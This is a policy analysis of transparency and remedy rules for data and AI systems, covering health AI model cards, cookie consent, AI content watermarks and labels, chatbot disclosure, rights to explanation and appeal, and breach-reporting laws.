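In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, the office proposed abolishing it. The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, issued in October 2026, the office added that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

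The office estimated that the whole rule would save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, many of them for outdated technology, so the total is a poor guide to what the cards cost.

The office originally wanted to remove 34 criteria, but *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software companies, welcomed several of the changes. The final version still removes the duty to provide model cards, effective 28 December 2026.

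#### Who the cards were for

The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards is plausible, since a doctor with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about a model's training data. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some argued the real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. These staff might open a card once before buying a tool and again when it seemed to be failing, so counting clinicians' clicks would miss most of the cards' value.

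This objection shows that the office measured the wrong thing, though not that the cards worked. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many hospital committees read the cards, or rejected or adjusted a tool because of them. Two years was enough time for the office to ask a sample of hospitals before repealing the rule, and the rule's defenders could have done the same.

The overlap with other rules is smaller than the office suggests. Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule, which is supposed to replace the cards, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals can hardly do that without information from the developer, so the cards helped them comply.

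Hospitals can now demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group with its own lawyers and data scientists will probably get it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Asking separately could also cost more overall. If 500 hospitals use the same sepsis alert, the developer can write one card for all of them instead of answering 500 questionnaires. Under Article 30, by contrast, a thousand firms write records and the regulator reads two.

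ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, argues that lower compliance costs will attract more competitors and give healthcare providers more choice. But the more products buyers can choose from, the more they need comparable information about them. Some developers may keep publishing cards for this reason. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, offers a template, but it is voluntary, and developers whose tools perform badly have the least reason to use it.

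The office could have simplified the card by shortening it to the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the patients on whom the developer tested it and its known limits. Abolishing the whole card is deregulation, at least for hospitals that can't get the information another way.

#### Records of what a system did

A model card describes how a tool performed in the developer's tests, but the tool may perform differently on a hospital's own patients. Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it, shows how useful records of actual decisions can be. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of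 its six AI suppliers in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials.

Medicare had not announced those demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit, so getting them on request was neither quick nor cheap in this case.

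## Notices, content labels and consent banners

Registers and model cards mostly serve specialists. Other rules require organisations to inform the general public, for example that a company wants to track them online, that a picture is AI-generated, or that they are chatting with a machine. A notice prevents harm only if the organisation shows it and people read it, understand it and can act on it.

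New York employers often fail to show job applicants the required notice, but the bigger problem with most notices is that few people read them. If a company shows a notice to 90% of its customers, 10% of them read it, half of the readers understand it and a fifth of those act on it, the notice changes what 0.9% of customers do. Forcing the company to show it to everyone would raise that figure only to 1%. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment.

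### What cookie banners cost

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, for example to remember a shopping basket or to recognise the same person on other sites. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent to store or read cookies unless they are strictly necessary for the service, so most sites ask for it with a banner.

The European Commission put the cost of compliance at €400 per website per year:

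10 million websites × 41% with a banner × €400 = €1.64 billion a year

It estimated users' time separately. An average user visits 100 websites a month, 85 of them with a banner, and spends 3.5 seconds on each:

85 banners × 3.5 seconds × 12 months ≈ 1 hour a year

The two banner rates, 41% and 85%, can both be right if popular sites are more likely to have banners. Across 337.5 million users, the total is about 334 million hours.

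The Commission valued that time at €11.2 billion if people were working, and at 30% to 70% of that for leisure, which it gave as €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion. The upper figure should be €7.8 billion. But the whole range is probably too high, because the hourly rate of €33.50 comes from a table of employers' labour costs, while the method requires pay after tax. Losing an hour a year is a small nuisance for each person, but it is still a waste if the banners protect nobody.

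### Whether banners give people a choice

Field experiments show that the design of a banner strongly affects what people choose. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German shopping website for more than 80,000 visitors. They concluded that if sites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That experiment had only 40 participants, but its result agrees with the larger one.

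It is hard to say what people would choose if banners weren't manipulative. The privacy group noyb puts the share who want tracking at 3–10% and says manipulative banners achieve consent rates of up to 90%. But *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomised banners and found that participants accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative designs. Some of them may not mind tracking, while others may just want to get to the page, and we can't tell which from a click on "accept".

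Many sites also ignore refusals. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to operate the banners on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data after a refusal. The software had to infer each cookie's purpose, so it will have misjudged some sites, but the problem is clearly widespread.

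Cookie consent therefore fails many people, who either accept without making a considered choice or refuse and don't get what they asked for. In a 2022 evaluation cited by the Commission, only 3 of the 30 authorities responsible for the cookie rule said it worked well, while 13 called it fair and 3 called it poor.

Abolishing the consent requirement would still be a mistake, because the requirement also makes it illegal to track someone who has refused. Banners are only one way to ask people whether they consent.

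### What the Data Omnibus would change

The Council rejected the Commission's idea of a browser signal but kept most of its other proposals on cookies, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

| Remedy | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with one click | Required | Required |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Purposes that need no consent | Include a site's own visitor statistics and security | Similar, plus measuring adverts matched only to the page |
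| Choice set once in the browser | Websites must obey it, except media services | Deleted |

One-click refusal has the best experimental support, since hiding the refusal button clearly distorts people's choices. The waiting period would mainly help people who return to the same sites. Someone who refuses cookies on a news site she visits weekly would see about three banners a year instead of up to 52. She would still see a banner on every new site that wants to track her.

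Exempting harmless purposes could remove some banners. A bakery's website that only counts its visitors would no longer need one if the data are anonymous and nobody uses them for anything else. This looks like real simplification, because visitors lose very little by being counted. A site would still need consent if its analytics supplier also used the data for its own purposes.

The Commission probably overestimated how many banners would disappear. It expected companies to save €820 million a year because half of the websites with banners could drop them. It also estimated that 60% of cookies would no longer need consent, but a site must keep its banner if any of its cookies still needs it. A site with ten cookies, six of them newly exempt, would save little.

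#### The browser signal

Browsers already send websites a user's preferred language, and the signal would have sent a tracking preference in much the same way. It would have helped people who never read banners, as long as they changed one setting.

Earlier attempts show why such a signal needs the force of law. Browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" setting around 2011, but most websites ignored it because no law required them to honour it. California later required businesses to honour a similar signal, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to do so.

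The Commission valued the time saved by the signal at about €500 million a year. It assumed 200 million users in its text but 50 million in its table. The estimate is correct only for 50 million users, since 200 million would save nearly €2 billion.

Google lobbied against the signal, arguing that it would devastate online advertising. noyb replies that people could still have consented to particular websites and purposes, and that media companies were exempt. Advertising revenue probably would have fallen, but largely because people would have found it easier to refuse consent. A better objection is that the signal would have given more power to browser makers, including Google, which makes the most popular browser. The design of that browser's settings page could have distorted choices as banners do now.

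The Commission had also considered letting the browser refuse consent by default, which 69% of people favoured in a 2016 survey. It rejected this option for an economic reason, that it "would go against the aim of making sufficient data available". That reason is legitimate to debate, but it is unrelated to simplifying the rules.

The Council's version would keep the protection largely intact and remove some of the formalities, but people would still have to do most of the clicking. Nineteen organisations have asked for the signal to return, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) supports making refusals last longer, but wants narrow exemptions and strict conditions for signals so that they don't become another way to track people. Even if Parliament revives the idea, people will have to wait, because the Commission's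 plan gave websites 24 months to comply and browser makers 48, according to PPC Land.

### Marks and labels on AI content

The AI Act has separate rules for marks that computers read and labels that people see. The provider of an AI system that generates content must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format. An organisation that publishes a deepfake, meaning artificial content that could pass for a real person, place or event, must disclose that the content is artificial.

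The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty has applied to new generators since the same day and to older ones, which had four extra months, since 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The labelling duty does not cover people who make deepfakes privately, and fraudsters will ignore it, so the Act's ban on sexual deepfake tools addresses the harm from sexual deepfakes more directly.

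#### How many generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the duty began. Only 19 (38%) added a machine-readable mark. Four (8%) always put a visible label on the image, and another five did so only if the user wanted it or had not paid to remove it.

Companies that had built their own model were much more likely to add a mark, and eight out of ten did. Many of the others relied on models from the same few developers, so a mark built into those models could cover dozens of apps. But the marking duty applies to the finished app or website, not to the model behind it. Enforcement may also be difficult, since only 3 of the 40 apps and websites found through ordinary searches had a provider in the EU.

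These results provide a baseline but don't measure compliance. By August 2026, about 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. Repeating the audit now would show whether the smaller apps are complying with the law.

#### Whether the marks survive

The most common mark in the audit was metadata, a note attached to the image file. Social media platforms often remove it automatically when someone uploads the image. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial.

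An invisible watermark in the pixels is harder to lose but can still be removed. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed 93–99% of the watermarks made with one scheme that had resisted earlier attacks. Most people who share a misleading picture won't bother to remove the watermark, so it can still help catch careless misuse.

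Text has no pixels to alter, so developers hide a watermark in the choice of words. When several words would fit, the model slightly favours those picked out by a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts how often they appear. Google has used this method in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic announced that it would use it in every Claude model released after 2 August 2026.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested Google's published version of text watermarking on two open models. Watermarking affected prose no more than running the model again did, although many users had complained that it would spoil the text. The correctness of computer code fell by three percentage points on one model and did not fall measurably on the other.

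Detection worked much less well. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56–59% of those twice as long. If a teacher checked 1,000 essays of the longer length, 100 of them written by a model that marks its text, the detector would catch about 57 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. On code it did little better than guessing, because often only one next word will work. The mark usually survives light editing but not translation or a complete rewrite.

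The companies' own systems may do better or worse, but outsiders can't check because the companies have not published the settings or matching texts with and without the mark. Each company also uses its own key, so someone who finds a suspicious text may have to ask several companies about it. A shared detection service and independent tests would make the marks far more useful without adding any work for readers.

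### Whether labels change what people believe

Visible labels influence people, though not always in the intended way. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to more than 7,500 Americans. Every label tested reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels stating only that the content was AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with it.

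Labels can also make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect. An AI label describes how content was made, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

Arguments seem to persuade people equally well whether or not they are labelled as AI-written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. This may be reasonable, since AI authorship doesn't make a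 good argument for paying student athletes any worse.

People can know that a video is fake and still be swayed by it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. People shown in deepfakes therefore can't count on a label to repair the damage. Removing the video or limiting its spread would help them more.

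### Chatbots that have to say so

Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A short notice can greatly change how people respond. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as skilled human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

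Unlike a privacy policy, that notice told customers something they didn't know at a moment when they could act on it by hanging up. People may be more used to chatbots now, so the effect could be smaller. The experiment shows that customers cared who was calling, but not that they were better off for declining.

The case for repeating the notice is weaker. New York requires companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California has a similar rule for users the company knows are children. Supporters hope the reminders will interrupt unhealthy attachment.

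Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users they are talking to a machine could do harm. Most users already know this, and some confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge or gossip. Reminding a lonely person that the only "friend" she talks to isn't real could deepen her distress, perhaps during a crisis.

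The argument that timed reminders carry a risk draws on earlier research about companion users, not on a trial of the reminders, so the size of the risk is unknown. Some users, especially children and people with delusions, may lose track of what they are talking to. Legislators could keep the opening notice and require an honest answer whenever someone asks, but test timed reminders before making them compulsory. New York also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, which is more likely to help someone in danger than a timed reminder.

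### Notices that work without many readers

Defenders of disclosure rules reply that a notice can be useful even if the public ignores it, because competitors, journalists and regulators may not. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) found that labelling was associated with a 64% reduction in the artificial trans fat that manufacturers put in their products. Only three studies contributed to that figure, but it suggests that having to publish a number can embarrass a company into improving it, which also benefits shoppers who never look at the label.

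Privacy policies work in a similar way in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company for deceiving its customers. A false statement in a privacy policy is convenient evidence of deception. In 2021 the commission settled with Flo Health, which had promised to keep health data from its period-tracking app private but had shared it with companies including Facebook and Google. Few users probably read the policy closely, but the case would have been harder to bring without that promise.

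This defence is strongest for machine-readable marks on AI content. A platform can check millions of uploads for a mark, then label the marked content, limit its spread or look for coordinated campaigns. The AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output but doesn't require platforms to show the marks. A 2025 California law is due to require large platforms to tell users about such marks from January 2027.

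The defence also partly applies to cookie banners. Bouhoula and colleagues could catch sites that didn't do what they said partly because the banners stated what each cookie was for. But websites could provide that information without interrupting 337 million people, by publishing it in a standard file that regulators' software checks automatically. They could then ask visitors for consent only to things a visitor might reasonably refuse.

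## Explanation, correction and appeal

People tend to ignore notices that arrive before anything has gone wrong, but someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read one. Data and AI laws give such a person up to four rights: to learn the reasons for the decision, to see the data behind it, to correct mistakes in that data, and to have a human reconsider the decision. The GDPR includes versions of all four, though its right to human intervention covers only fully automated decisions. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person made the decision with help from a high-risk system, but this will probably have little effect until the delayed high-risk rules start.

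A borrower who finds somebody else's unpaid debt in her credit file can have it removed and apply for the loan again. Her complaint may also reveal a wider fault, such as the credit agency mixing up people with similar names. Other victims benefit only if the agency, a regulator or a court then looks for them.

### Errors in credit reports

The best evidence on correction comes from American credit reports, which people have for decades had a legal right to dispute. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so. For the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national agencies. Participants disputed possible errors through the ordinary legal procedure, and the scoring company FICO calculated how the corrections affected their credit scores.

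| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 52 | 5.2% |

More than half of the people whose scores changed saw a difference of less than 20 points. The 5.2% who moved into a better category matter most, because they might get a cheaper car loan. About 200 million Americans have credit files, so the same share of them would be roughly 10 million people.

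Only 3.9% of the people invited to the study took part, and those who suspected an error may have been keener to join. A changed report doesn't prove that the consumer was right, since an agency removes an account if it can't confirm that the account exists. The agencies made every requested change for only 97 participants (9.7%). But participants mostly disputed negative information, so the study provides little evidence about errors in people's favour.

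Without help, few people check their credit reports this carefully. A fact sheet, *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimate that 1.3% to 3.9% of people with active credit disputed an item, compared with 26% in the study. Participants may have been finding errors that had built up over years, which would explain part of the difference, but many errors probably still go unchallenged.

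A year later, researchers interviewed 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), 84 still believed that their report was wrong, and 42 of those planned to give up. Their most common reason was that the error was unimportant or that they weren't interested in pursuing it, so some may have lost little. More worryingly, 49 of the 121 said the credit reporting agency had never told them the result, and 29 of the 56 who remembered a reply said it gave no explanation.

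Successful corrections nearly always lasted. When the researchers rechecked the reports of 202 people, a deleted item had reappeared for only 2 of them. This may be because Congress tightened the law in 1996 to stop lenders from resubmitting information they had found to be wrong.

### How few people appeal

Appeals are also rare in other fields, although many succeed. The table's insurance figures come from the health research organisation KFF, and its figures on copyright claims come from YouTube's transparency report.

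| Decision | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to approve treatment in advance, private Medicare plans, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or partly |
| Refusal to pay a claim, HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Less than 1% | 44% |
| Automated copyright claims on YouTube, first half of 2021 | About 0.5% | 60% |

Software made nearly all of the YouTube claims, while staff made many of the insurance decisions. The figures therefore show how people respond to an unfavourable decision, not how accurate automated decisions are.

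The reversal rates don't measure how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But uncorrected errors could easily outnumber corrected ones. The Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023 and reversed about 306,000 of those refusals on appeal. If one in five of the unappealed refusals was wrong, about 565,000 wrong refusals remained in place.

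An insurer that loses four in five appeals ought to find out why its first decisions are so poor, but it has little financial reason to when nearly nine in ten patients don't appeal. Regulators could use reversal rates to decide whom to inspect, and could require an organisation that keeps losing for the same reason to reopen similar cases. Suppose a software fault wrongly cuts off 1,000 people's benefits, 100 appeal, and 80 win. Without a duty to reopen the other cases, 920 people remain without benefits because of a fault the agency now knows about.

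### What access requests have exposed

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used their GDPR rights to find out how software managed them. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Ola had to explain how it calculated drivers' fraud scores and used their profiles to allocate rides. The companies had argued that the information was a trade secret. Uber later had to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

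Access requests can also supply data for research that one person could hardly do alone. Academics at Oxford University analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used their access rights to obtain the records. They found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it introduced dynamic pricing.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder for companies to avoid explaining credit scores. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the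 decision.

The second ruling, in February 2025, involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data. The agency could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

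That kind of explanation is useful because the customer can act on it. If she is told "You would have passed without the unpaid bill from 2022", she knows what to check, which she wouldn't learn from a list of 200 weighted variables. But a ruling that clarifies everyone's rights may come years after the original refusal, and the drivers needed a union and specialist campaigners to bring their case.

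### Colorado keeps the remedies

Colorado's new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on rights to explanation, correction and appeal. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* contrasts it with the repealed act, which required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, such as whether to hire someone. Organisations must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

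The person can then see the personal data, correct factual errors and ask for a human review. For example, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can therefore correct a wrong employment date, but she has to rely on the human review to challenge a wrong prediction that she would be a poor employee.

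#### The business objections

In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the state's draft rules for applying the law. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that companies can't always trace data through several suppliers and name every source. The draft would give a company that doesn't hold the relevant data 15 days to list everyone who does. The Chamber wants companies to have 45 days and to have to name only their direct supplier. The extra time seems reasonable, but people need to know where an error came from, or it may return with the next update.

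The Chamber also opposes giving people their final scores, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. This is a real concern for fraud detection, where a criminal could submit slightly different applications and watch the score change, but it is less convincing for a hiring tool. Colorado could follow the approach in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and let a regulator see the disputed information before a company withholds it.

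Crenshaw says the statute requires only that a human reviewer be trained and have authority to override the decision. But according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence, have information about the system's inputs and limitations, and not default to its output. Without these conditions, a reviewer could just reread the score and agree with it.

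Reviews need not cost much, because few people ask for them. If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 2% request a review and each review takes half an hour, the work adds up to 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job. Companies can also avoid some reviews, since they owe one only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The state should make clear that a company can't use this limit to refuse reviews just because its software makes many mistakes.

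Perhaps the most important dispute is about who receives an explanation. The draft rules presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and reached the same conclusion. The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may have reached that conclusion independently. That can happen, but the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which the applicant doesn't have. Without the presumption, an employer could decide that its tool fell outside the law and tell applicants nothing, as employers in New York can.

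### Refusing access requests

The European Commission wants to let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The German government had pushed for limits on abusive requests, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. Some people request their data from a small company hoping it will make a mistake, then demand compensation. Others offer to withdraw a burdensome request in return for money.

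But people have good reasons to request data for other purposes. The Uber and Ola drivers wanted to challenge dismissals and understand their pay. The companies accused them of abusing the right of access to help a union, but a Dutch court rejected that argument in 2021. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could obtain her medical records to prepare a case against her dentist, and didn't have to give a reason. The Commission's wording would have encouraged organisations to reopen such disputes.

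The member states narrowed the proposal during negotiations. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the organisation to show abusive intent, taking all the circumstances into account. This would deal with the compensation hunters without penalising everyone who wants evidence. However, the draft's examples of abuse include requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer might use against a worker gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

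The GDPR already allows organisations to refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, so clearer guidance on that rule might be enough. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals with cost better, by confirming that an organisation has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. This limits the work without asking a company to judge the motives of someone who may be about to sue it.

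### From a ban to a permission

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless the person consents, a law authorises them or they are necessary for a contract. The Commission would instead permit these decisions under certain conditions, and would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could then become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

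The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the member states' compromise would keep the prohibition and move the clarification about contracts to a recital, which guides courts but isn't binding. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move and calls the clarification the Commission's most useful one on Article 22. The practical difference may be modest, because an online lender could probably automate its refusals under either version and would still have to offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

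Since February 2026, UK organisations have been able to make most fully automated decisions without consent, a contract or specific legal authority. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions, and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A British employer can therefore reject job applicants automatically more easily than before, but must reconsider if they object.

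### Remedies without prevention

Colorado, the UK and the Commission have all moved towards looser controls before a decision and more reliance on remedies afterwards. Remedies work best when people can see the error, prove it and recover what they lost. Someone whose file contains a stranger's debt has a strong reason to complain, and a bank statement may settle the matter. A preventive programme might never have found that mistake.

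Whether remedies or prevention does more good depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 90% of them learn that software was involved, 10% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 72 errors, while a test before launch that eliminated a tenth of the errors would prevent 100. If 30% appealed, they would correct 216. An explanation with a link to a short appeal form could therefore correct more errors than a mediocre test would prevent. But if only 5% of people knew about the software, appeals would correct just 12 errors, even at the 30% rate.

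Hiring looks more like the last case. Employers rarely explain a rejection, and the students who looked for New York's required notices found very few. Colorado's law will help applicants whose employers obey it, but applicants who don't get an explanation won't know that they were owed one.

Individual rights are also poorly suited to finding discrimination. If a tool invites 50% of men and 35% of equally qualified women to an interview, a rejected woman may receive accurate data and a truthful explanation that other candidates scored higher. She has nothing to correct, and a reviewer who looks only at her file may see nothing wrong. To find the disparity, someone has to compare results for all applicants, which the repealed Colorado law would have encouraged employers to do. Discrimination law still applies, but she would need evidence of the pattern to use it.

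Some losses are also hard to reverse. A landlord who corrects a tenant's record after a month may already have let the flat to someone else, and a late approval can't always undo the harm from delayed treatment. In these cases it is much better to prevent the error or review the refusal before it takes effect.

Colorado may have lost less from the repeal than it seems, because companies would have assessed themselves, and self-assessments have a poor record elsewhere. The state could make the remaining rights more useful by requiring large organisations to report how many people appeal, how many succeed and why. These organisations could also have a human reconsider a small random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the reviewers overturned 20% of them, the organisation would know that its appeals process was missing many errors and could look for the cause.

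## Incident and breach reporting

People can only appeal against harm they know about. If a thief copies a hospital's patient records, the patients may only find out years later, when someone borrows money in their names. Incident-reporting laws therefore require organisations to tell the authorities, and sometimes the victims, when something goes wrong.

### How a reporting duty works

A reporting law has to specify which incidents count, how quickly the organisation must report them, and to whom. The benefit depends on what the recipient does with the report. A regulator that hears about the hospital's breach can order the hospital to warn the patients, can tell other hospitals about the weakness the thief exploited, or can investigate whether the hospital was careless.

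If the reporting threshold is low, serious cases can get lost among thousands of trivial ones, and if it is high, the organisation decides for itself whether an incident was serious. A short deadline gets warnings out early, but the organisation may not yet know what happened. Because a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the people who know most about the incident have a reason to write as little as possible.

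| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection regulator |
| US crash-reporting order | Crashes soon after an automated driving system was in use, above set levels of severity | Five days for serious crashes | Federal road safety regulator |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest harms | Market surveillance authority |
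| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services |

### Data breaches

European regulators received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey. That is about 160,000 a year and 22% more than the year before, though we can't tell from the total whether breaches became more common or companies reported a larger share of them. Many of the incidents are minor. In Ireland, about half of the breaches that companies and public bodies reported in 2024 involved correspondence sent to the wrong person.

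The GDPR has a higher threshold for telling the people affected. An organisation must tell them only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. If it decides not to tell them, the regulator can order it to.

#### Do the laws reduce identity theft?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where states passed breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version of their analysis, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%.

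Even a small percentage can be worth a lot. Identity theft cost Americans and their companies $56 billion in 2005, and breaches caused up to 35% of the cases whose origin was known. If they also caused 35% of the losses, a 6.1% reduction would save about $1.2 billion a year:

$56 billion × 0.35 × 0.061 ≈ $1.2 billion

This is near the top of the plausible range, because breaches may cause a much smaller share of the thefts that nobody can trace.

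It is less clear how the laws achieve this. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), disclosure is supposed to make companies more careful because they want to keep their customers and avoid lawsuits. Customers who get a notice may also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit file. The paper calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

Kesari (2024) used identity theft reports since 2000 to estimate the effects of the laws' individual provisions. According to the abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen has published, a basic duty to inform consumers had a small effect, as did letting them sue. Requiring companies to notify the state regulator as well reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. But laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches seemed to increase it by 4%.

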